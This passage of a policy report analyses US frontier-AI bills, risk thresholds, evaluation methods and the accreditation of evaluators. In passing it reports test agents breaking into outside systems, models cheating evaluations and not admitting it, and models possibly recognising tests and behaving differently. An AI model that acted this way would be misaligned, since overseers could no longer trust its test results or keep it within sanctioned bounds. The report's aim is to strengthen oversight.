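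The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. CAISI could also require a company to keep its models' capability growth within stated bounds and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would then have to judge how fast a company's models were improving, as well as how dangerous each one was. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait".

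A rule about internal deployment also needs to define when deployment begins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that only required testing before internal use would have mandated the activity that went wrong. Someone has to check the test environment before the model runs in it. Evaluators could begin with a few agents and no network connection, and expand the test only after reading the logs. They would also need to see warnings from training, such as the improvised message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

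### What counts as a catastrophe

The July bill's threshold for catastrophic risk was more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk had to be foreseeable and material, and the model had to contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

- give help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
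- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices did not count as property damage. The definition also excluded lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

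These numbers are becoming a reference point. A confidential Anthropic proposal would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm above the same thresholds, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Clear thresholds help, but they are arbitrary. An attack that injured 49 people would fall outside the definition, though the same weakness might later allow an attack that injures 5,000.

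The bill partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four events a developer would have to report need not cause any harm. One is loss of control of a model, which on the commentary's reading includes any escape from a test sandbox. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, even though its known damage was far below $1 billion.

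### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO had to judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) already had this definition.

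In its simplest form, the test multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the size of the loss and compares the result with the expected benefit. Suppose Tern's new model will bring benefits worth $2 billion in its first year, and the only catastrophe to consider is an attack with an engineered virus that would kill 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $1 trillion. The verdict then depends on the chance that the model, with its safeguards on, makes such an attack possible during the year.

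| Assumed chance of an attack in the year | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion | Acceptable |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $2 billion | Unacceptable |

The break-even point is 1 in 500. Given the same test results, an IVO that thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 will approve Tern's precautions, and one that thinks it is 1 in 100 will reject them. A tenfold change in the number of deaths would also reverse the verdict.

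Experts can differ by more than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with a departing colleague's warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Other researchers consider such a figure far too high. An assessor could not use his estimate directly in Tern's calculation, because it concerns AI in general, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base a better one on.

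It would also take a long time to learn from experience which assessors are careful. Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But even if the true chance of an attack in any given year were 1 in 100, there would be a 99 per cent chance of a year without one, after which the careless assessor would look as good as the careful one.

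The benefit estimate is just as uncertain. If Tern's customers could get most of the same value from last year's model, the new one might add only $200 million, and Tern would fail even at 1 in 1,000. The bill did not specify which comparison to use. It also did not distinguish public benefits from profits for Tern's shareholders, though most of the people who would die in an epidemic would receive none of those profits.

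The test permits almost any risk if the benefit is large enough. A model worth $200 billion a year could pass with a nearly one in five chance of killing 100,000 people. Few voters would accept that risk for that benefit, which is the best reason not to use the test alone.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release. The objection is correct about the decision to release. An IVO would at least review the largest companies' precautions, but nobody outside a middle-tier company would have to judge whether its analysis was reasonable.

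One way to improve the estimates is to have people other than developers make them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) observes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers priced the same scenario, the spread between their figures would show officials how uncertain the estimates were. Insurers would probably estimate the size of a loss better than its probability, because an epidemic costs much the same whether or not AI helped cause it.

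### Other ways to set the limit

Developers mostly avoid these sums by setting capability thresholds, such as Tern's limit of 80 per cent on a virology test. A tester can check whether a model has crossed a threshold without guessing how many terrorists might use the model. But the developer chooses the threshold, and can move it when a promising model gets close. The July bill would have made a large developer publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. This would have discouraged quiet changes, but it would not have fixed a threshold that was too high from the start.

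Another approach counts only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is fair to developers, because stopping a chatbot from repeating what is in a library book protects nobody. But it is hard to decide what counts as an existing tool. If every developer compares its model with the best one already on sale, and each new model is 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the added risk of each release looks modest, yet after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was. The July bill partly blocked this argument. It excluded information that was publicly accessible in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so Tern could cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The clause on weapons was less clear, because its only test was whether the model's assistance was "not publicly available". A company could argue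 that a rival's free model had made the assistance public.

Nuclear and aviation regulators use fixed ceilings on risk. American nuclear regulators work to a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If Congress set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for a mass-casualty attack, Tern's model, at 1 in 1,000, would fail however useful it was. A ceiling would also have to account for the number of models in use. The break-even risk in Tern's case was 1 in 500. If fifty models each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be almost 10 per cent.

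Setting a risk ceiling means deciding how much risk the public will tolerate, so elected officials should set it, not Tern or its assessor. Someone must still estimate the model's actual risk. Aircraft engineers can measure how often a valve fails and combine thousands of such measurements, but nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model, and a terrorist blocked by one safeguard will look for a way around it.

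In a safety case, the developer instead writes a structured argument that its system is safe enough for a particular use, and supports each step with evidence. Tern might argue that an amateur cannot make a virus with its model, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because the filter withholds it. An assessor would then look for flaws in each reason. A multiple-choice test is poor evidence that the model lacks practical knowledge, and outsiders get past the filter 31 times in 100, so the assessor can reject both reasons without estimating any probability. The risk reports in the Massachusetts plan would work similarly.

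Safety cases have weaknesses too. A company with good writers can make a thin argument look thorough, and someone still has to decide what "safe enough" means. Safety cases would work best if government set a ceiling on risk and the developer had to argue that its model stays below it.

King would leave such criteria out of the statute because today's standards will soon be wrong. That is a good reason to keep particular tests and capability thresholds out of law, but it doesn't apply to a tolerable number of deaths, since there is no reason to change that number when a new model appears. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards that models must meet, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

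### Which harms come first?

The July definition would exclude some large harms. If a fraudster used a model to cheat a million pensioners of $2,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not qualify, because they would come from a million separate incidents and the model would be under human direction. If a chatbot encouraged sixty teenagers, each in a separate conversation, to hurt themselves, that would not qualify either.

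The case for putting catastrophic harm first is that courts and regulators can do little after an event such as an epidemic, whereas a job applicant rejected because of discrimination can sue, even if the remedy is inadequate. Evaluators who understand both AI and biological weapons are also scarce, and a long list of other duties could keep them from assessing those risks.

Consumer and civil rights groups have worried about this ordering for years. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), civil society members of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's consortium asked that attention to novel risks not come "at the expense of" work on harms that already threaten people's opportunities and freedoms. The Consumer Federation of America's *Kitchen Table AI Policy* calls for a focus on the damage AI companies are doing today. The two kinds of harm can also overlap. The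 Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) objected that the institute's draft guidance on misuse excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, each of which it said was likely to contribute to the risk of misuse.

Some of this argument depended on catastrophic risk being hypothetical. A policy paper from the California State Assembly contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors wrote that frontier risks once thought hypothetical had become documented concerns, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. These incidents make a catastrophe more credible, but none came close to killing fifty people, so they don't show how likely one is.

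Evaluators are better equipped to measure some everyday harms. An auditor can use an employer's records to work out how often a tool rejects women, but has no comparable records for engineered epidemics. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) observes that assessment against a defined standard can be highly effective at prompting action, such as a required repair or a ban on sale. A standard for discrimination could therefore be ready sooner than one for biological risk. The discrimination standard would still need a sensible scope. According to the National Academies, advocates asked why New York City's audits of hiring tools did not cover disability.

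States may still regulate these harms if a federal bill leaves them out. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill after its sponsors narrowed preemption to leave child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to Capitol Releases. ARI was less confident and feared that loose drafting could preempt state patient and consumer safety laws. But a state's power to punish harm to children does not ensure that anyone independent will check for it before a product goes on sale.

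The best place to look depends on the harm. An evaluator at Tern could learn little about discrimination by an employer who had built a hiring tool on Tern's model, because the employer would hold the applicants' records and make the final decisions. Harm to children who use Tern's own chatbot would be easier to examine there, because Tern runs the product and keeps the logs. An evaluator already there to check for catastrophic risk could sample conversations with young users at modest extra cost, with help from someone who knows about child development. A standard that began with catastrophic risk could add that check within a year or two, long before people agree on how likely an engineered epidemic is.

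## How must tests be run for their results to count?

A limit on risk is useful only if somebody can measure whether a model stays below it. Federal guidance on how to do that is voluntary and unfinished. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. NIST conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and it was still not final in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

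Both documents deal mainly with what a model can do. The network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. Assessing catastrophic risk requires all three, so an evaluator who followed the guide exactly would still do much of that work without agreed rules.

### From a claim to a set of tasks

An evaluator should begin by writing down the claim the test is meant to support. The fictional Tern Labs wants to claim that its model cannot help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, but its test of 200 multiple-choice virology questions shows only that the model can answer 71 per cent of them. A test is valid if it measures what the evaluator says it measures, so Tern's test is not valid for the claim about amateurs.

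A standard could require evaluators to record the claim they are testing, the capability they mean to measure, what the test leaves out and which result would count against the claim, all before the first run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice. Preregistration would stop an evaluator from running ten tests and reporting only the three that came out well.

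But no standard can list the tasks that show whether an amateur could grow a virus. Choosing those tasks takes a virologist who knows which laboratory steps usually go wrong, and the list will change as models improve. The network also warns that automatic marking pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can mark easily. A better test for Tern would have people describe a failed experiment to the model and specialists judge its advice, though this would be slower and more expensive than marking 200 ticked boxes.

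The tasks must also be hard enough to find the limits of what a model can do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its hacking suites, tasks that would take a person up to 12 hours. The suite could therefore show that the models were very capable, but not how hard a task had to be before they began to fail.

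### Setting up the model

A model under test needs instructions, tools and a budget. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If the budget is too small, the model may run out partway through a task it could otherwise have finished.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inference compute affects test results. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All six had the same software and instructions, with compute budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. Each model made five separate attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without. The paper also used earlier results from two sets of hacking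 tasks.

Larger budgets raised scores a great deal on some benchmarks and little on others. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on programming tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The largest effect was on hacking. The institute estimated the length of hacking task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

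A developer whose framework called for stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon passed eight hours could stay under the limit by testing with a small token budget, and every number it published would be true. A standard could prevent this by requiring scores at several budgets and a statement of whether the score was still rising at the largest. The evaluator would still have to judge how much a realistic attacker could spend, since a foreign intelligence service can afford far more tokens than a lone criminal.

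Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a bigger budget is one way to do it. Evaluators also reword instructions, add tools and adjust settings. For a dangerous capability, the main risk is trying too little, because a determined attacker may try harder than the evaluator did. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting until the score goes up may only have found tricks that suit those particular questions. The network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets, with two to five tasks for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting, and the rest for a final score. The evaluator should not look at the final set until the adjusting is over. A standard could require this split and a record of every setting tried, but it could not rule out that a cleverer instruction would have drawn out a better performance.

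#### The test environment

Internet access is easier to standardise. CAISI once ran SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted. It has since decided to run programming tests offline and to limit hacking tests to approved sites and software downloads.

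Safety is another reason to restrict access. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* says that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. Such tests can be worthwhile, but when an evaluator does not isolate the agents, a standard could require a written reason and a named person able to stop the run.

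### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and an evaluator lets it try every task five times. Its average score across attempts will be about 50 per cent. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score will be about 97 per cent, and if all five must succeed, about 3 per cent. The right rule depends on the claim being tested. Counting any success makes sense for claims about misuse by a hacker who can keep trying, but a hospital that needs the right answer every time should look at how often all five attempts succeed. A standard should require evaluators to name their rule and publish results for each task.

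Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, and this takes repeated runs because a single run cannot reveal inconsistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. An agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under identical conditions, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make it fail. The comment calls these findings preliminary, but recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

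Many tasks have no single correct answer, so evaluators often have another AI model grade the responses. The network recommends comparing the grading model's grades with human grades on a representative sample. A standard could set the sample size and require the evaluator to publish how often the grades differed.

A model can also earn credit without doing the task. Evaluators call this cheating, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes agents that looked up published solutions and others that satisfied the automated grader without making the required fix. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit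 it when asked, so evaluators have to read the transcripts or have software search them.

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, but the model's cheating badly disrupted the measurement. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

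| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so there was little evidence about long tasks even before METR discarded any attempts. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

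METR publishes results both with and without counting cheating as failure. This is a better model for a standard than requiring evaluators always to count it as failure. In a hacking test, a criminal might use the same unexpected way in, so ignoring it would understate the danger.

### How a leading benchmark failed

SWE-bench Verified shows how a carefully made test can become misleading. In each task, a model must fix the code in response to a real bug report from one of 12 open-source software projects, and the grader then runs tests the model has not seen. To build the benchmark, experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people checking each one. OpenAI kept 500 and released the benchmark in August 2024. AI developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

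Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI investigated the remaining failures by auditing 138 problems that one of its older models did not consistently solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that the tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

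That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. A model that solved all the others without cheating would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already close to the highest meaningful score. Earlier reviewers had missed many of the faulty problems, and so had outsiders. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, mentions a previous estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors.

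The other fault was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test material. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score, slightly more than the whole industry's progress in the previous six months.

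OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

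Faulty marking made models look worse than they were, while contamination and copying made them look better, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI considers coding measurements in decisions under its safety framework, so the errors could affect risk judgments as well as advertising.

Keeping test questions secret reduces contamination. NIST's new platform does this by testing models on unseen data, and will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding broken questions. A standard could require an independent reviewer to audit a sample of any secret test each year, and require the test's owner to publish questions once they are no longer in use.

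### When a model recognises a test

Even a fresh, well-marked test can give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. The network's guide warns that clues in the instructions can cause this. A model may write in its reasoning that it thinks it is being evaluated, but it may also notice the clues without mentioning them. The guide calls measuring this unstated recognition an open line of research.

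Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected laboratory conditions and ran the engine more cleanly there. Engineers designed that deception, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, which would make the difference harder to find.

The possibility that a model behaves differently in tests affects good results much more than bad ones. If a model gives dangerous help in a test, the evaluator knows it can do so. If it refuses, the evaluator has learned only how it behaves in tests and still has to argue that it will behave the same way elsewhere. Repeating the same test will not solve this problem, because even 30,000 refusals are only evidence of how the model behaves under test conditions.

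Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of ordinary use, and report any sign that the model recognised the test. A standard could require all of this, but it could not specify how far to trust good results from a model that may still have recognised the test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, has urged NIST to support better methods. METR, which saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, argues that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade a company's monitors. Establishing this would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Until methods improve, an assessor should not accept a model's good behaviour in tests as the only reason to release it.

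### How much a result can prove

If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the tasks are independent examples of a larger class, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, so the model's success rate on the whole class could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

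Tern's model scored 71 per cent on 200 questions, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so even the top of the range is below the company's limit of 80. If Tern had followed the network's advice and kept only 50 questions for the final score, the margin would have been nearly 13 points and the top of the range would have exceeded the limit. Good elicitation therefore requires a larger test. A standard could specify in advance whether a limit applies to the score or to the top of the range. For dangerous capabilities, the limit should apply to the top of the range, because otherwise a company could benefit from running a small, imprecise test.

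The margin also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all questions of the same type. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that the second estimate is less certain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Lawmakers nearly always care about the second, because their concerns extend beyond Tern's 200 questions. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question separately. This can narrow the margin, but it relies on more assumptions, which the evaluator should disclose.

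#### Rare failures

Safeguards are harder to test because even a low failure rate can be dangerous. Suppose testers send 300 independent requests to Tern's filter and it blocks them all. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of blocking all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, when a test produces no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

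| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A specialist who spent one minute on each answer would need 500 hours to check 30,000 answers. Even then, the result would only estimate the chance that one request gets through, and an assessor would need many other estimates to turn it into a yearly risk of an attack.

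These bounds are also optimistic, because test items are often related. If the 300 requests were really 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the filter treated every wording alike, the testers would have only 30 independent trials and an upper bound of almost 10 per cent. Related items also widen the margin on ordinary scores. If 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five, and a model that solved one task in a group always solved the others, the margin would be 22 points instead of 10. Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. A standard could require evaluators to say how they grouped related items and to calculate the margin accordingly.

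Somebody who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal, concentrate on whatever almost worked and share successful methods. Tern's staff got one request in 100 past the filter, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 5 per cent for requests like theirs. Outsiders got 31 past it, far too many to put down to luck, so they were in effect running a different test.

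For deliberate attacks, an evaluator should report how much effort the attackers made as well as how often the attacks succeeded. If a report says that four specialists spent 80 hours and found no general way past the filter, an assessor can see how hard the filter was tested, which a count of blocked requests doesn't show. A standard could set a minimum number of hours, but the evaluator would still have to choose the attackers and judge when they had tried hard enough.

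### Reporting the result

Much of this work is wasted if the report gives only a score. The network wants evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company that hosted it, the test code version and all relevant settings. The host matters because the same model can perform worse on a faulty or cheaper configuration. Under NIST's draft, evaluators should also give a margin of error and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

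An acceptable report on Tern might state that outside testers sent 100 requests of their own to a named version of the model with its filter on, and that 31 obtained dangerous help. It would give the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate, which is 22 to 40 per cent if the requests were independent. It would also say how many hours the testers spent and what they did not try. Some details would help an attacker, so evaluators could send the successful requests to Tern and the regulator and publish the rest. A standard can specify nearly everything in such a report, but the evaluator must still judge whether the results justify a conclusion about the danger, and should have to explain the reasoning.

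### Is the science ready for binding standards?

Opponents of binding standards can cite most of the evidence above. Binding rules could freeze poor methods in place. If a 2025 law had required developers to measure programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, it would have depended on a discredited test within months, and the test's obvious successor was faulty too. CDT, which is sympathetic to outside assessment, calls assessing AI "an open technical and policy challenge" and finds little agreement about the key risks. NIST avoids prescribing methods in its outline of an international testing standard, and cites the "lack of maturity" of some methods as one reason.

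The cost of testing strengthens the objection. The network admits it does not know which of its steps evaluators with little money should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. If a law required every step, small evaluators might drop out and leave the work to a few large firms.

The usual reply is that rules on process and reporting can come first. Such rules would require testers to state the claim in advance, keep the logs, search them for cheating, publish the settings and give a margin of error. These requirements do not depend on any benchmark, and they would have been as useful in 2024 as they are now. People also found many of the faults described above by following such practices. METR knew that its estimate was unreliable because it had looked for cheating, and OpenAI found the broken tasks by auditing them.

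NIST seems to be moving toward custom assessments in place of one-size-fits-all tests. Its draft NIST AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for building them, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

Even if Tern registered its multiple-choice test in advance, published every setting and calculated the margin perfectly, the test would still not support its claim. Process rules cannot catch this problem, so an adequacy assessment is also needed.

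Congress could put the rules on process and reporting in a statute and have NIST maintain a separate list of suitable tests. Each test would expire on a set date unless a new audit supported keeping it. The statistical rules could be binding from the start. An evaluator who claims that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 requests should have to show about 30,000 independent trials or explain what other evidence supports the figure.

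## Who decides which evaluators are qualified?

Even under good testing rules, the evaluator has to choose the tasks, find people able to attack a filter and judge what the results prove. Under most current American rules, the developer decides whether an evaluator is qualified to do this. The White House's September accord leaves open who qualifies. Illinois requires a compliance auditor to have demonstrated competence, but no official checks this before the audit begins. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has the same gap for compliance audits. The fictional Tern Labs could hire a firm with little experience of frontier models, and an official might object only after the report came out.

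Lawmakers have several ways to take this decision away from developers.

| Design | Who approves | Main evidence | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act licence | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A plan of methods and staff; independence from the AI industry | The Under Secretary, who must revoke on certain findings |
| California SB 813 designation | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications and proposed methods | The same agency |
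| California AB 1405 registration | Nobody judges competence in advance | The auditor's own account of its credentials and procedures | The same agency, which refers accountants to their own board |
| New York A. 11636 accreditation | A state office | Staff expertise; ability to handle conflicts of interest | The same office |
| Private accreditation | An accreditation body that follows ISO/IEC 17011 | Assessment against an international competence standard | The accreditation body |
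| NIST's laboratory accreditation programme | NIST | Assessment against ISO/IEC 17025 | NIST |
| Supervised profession, like company auditing | A board that government oversees | Registration, then repeated inspection of finished work | The board |

### What the states would check

Registration is the least demanding way to qualify evaluators. Under AB 1405, whose text CalMatters reproduces, an auditor gives California's Government Operations Agency a list of its credentials, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency posts these online with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must assign staff who collectively have the skills for the job, but the agency does not test this beforehand. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the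 auditor is a licensed accountant, the agency passes the case to the state's accountancy board, which presumably has little expertise in scientific fields such as virology.

Even a register is expensive to run. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee. The upper figure equals CAISI's whole budget. If 100 auditors covered the cost through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small specialist might decide not to register.

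SB 813 requires more of applicants to become IVOs, who must document their qualifications and propose benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency will consider whether the applicant's staff have enough technical expertise. The enacted text on GovBuddy also requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of factors including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Under an early version preserved by CalMatters, the state's Attorney General would have approved evaluators for renewable three-year terms. The final law sets no term, which is a loss because a renewal date makes the approver review an evaluator even if nobody has complained.

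New York State Assembly bill A. 11636 would make accreditation depend on expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. It would also let developers choose their own verifiers until 2029 and let the state office inspect the unredacted reports. The office could therefore read some of a verifier's work before deciding whether to accredit it.

### What accreditation can vouch for

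In many other industries, governments let accreditation bodies decide which evaluators are qualified. An accreditation body examines an evaluator's records, watches its staff at work and returns periodically. ISO/IEC 17011, a standard from the two main international standards organisations, sets out how accreditation bodies should do this. They judge each evaluator against a separate competence standard for the kind of work it does.

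- **ISO/IEC 17025** is for testing laboratories. They must validate their methods, work out their margins of error and show that their staff can carry out the tests. It suits model testing.
- **ISO/IEC 17020** is for inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgment to decide whether something meets general requirements. An adequacy assessment is closest to this.
- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in 2025, is for firms that certify how a company manages its AI. Their work resembles a compliance audit.

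Accreditation has a stated scope, and an evaluator accredited for one kind of work may be incompetent at another, so a law that required only "an accredited evaluator" would do little to ensure that the evaluator was qualified for the job. A laboratory might be accredited to run a particular programming benchmark, and the accreditation body could check that the laboratory isolates its agents, reads its logs and calculates its margins of error correctly. Those checks would have been valuable in 2026, when agents reached real systems during several cybersecurity tests. But there is no generally accepted test of whether a chatbot can help an amateur grow a virus, so an accreditation body has little basis for checking that part of a laboratory's work.

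NIST already accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). LIMSforum's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP)* says NIST can open a programme for a new field when Congress mandates one, an agency acts or a private organisation asks, so AI testing would not need a new institution. About 630 laboratories send NVLAP information each year, and PolicyRisk's *Lab Cred Check* puts the average time at three hours.

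NVLAP can require little paperwork where the rules specify exactly what to test. For example, when federal rules on health software changed, a laboratory already in the programme could update its scope by sending NIST a signed self-declaration, supporting documents and a list of key staff. Self-declaration would work badly for frontier models, because a laboratory could truthfully declare that it followed an approved method long after that method no longer suited newer models.

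Company auditing relies more on supervision than on approval. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after auditors failed to stop huge frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. It inspects a sample of their finished audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for most others. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

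In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors often choose audits that look risky, so the average audit is probably better. Still, registered firms run by licensed accountants did all of these audits, which is a good reason not to rely on a one-time credential check. A similar supervisor for AI evaluators would rerun some of their tests and read their logs. It would need staff about as skilled as the evaluators, and CAISI's current budget would not pay for many.

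### The licence in the FRONTIER Act

The federal licence would apply only to IVOs. An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan covering five subjects:

1. the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use;
2. how it would prescribe remedies and check that the developer had applied them;
3. how it would keep its methods up to date;
4. which subcontractors it would use;
5. the qualifications of everyone who would do the work.

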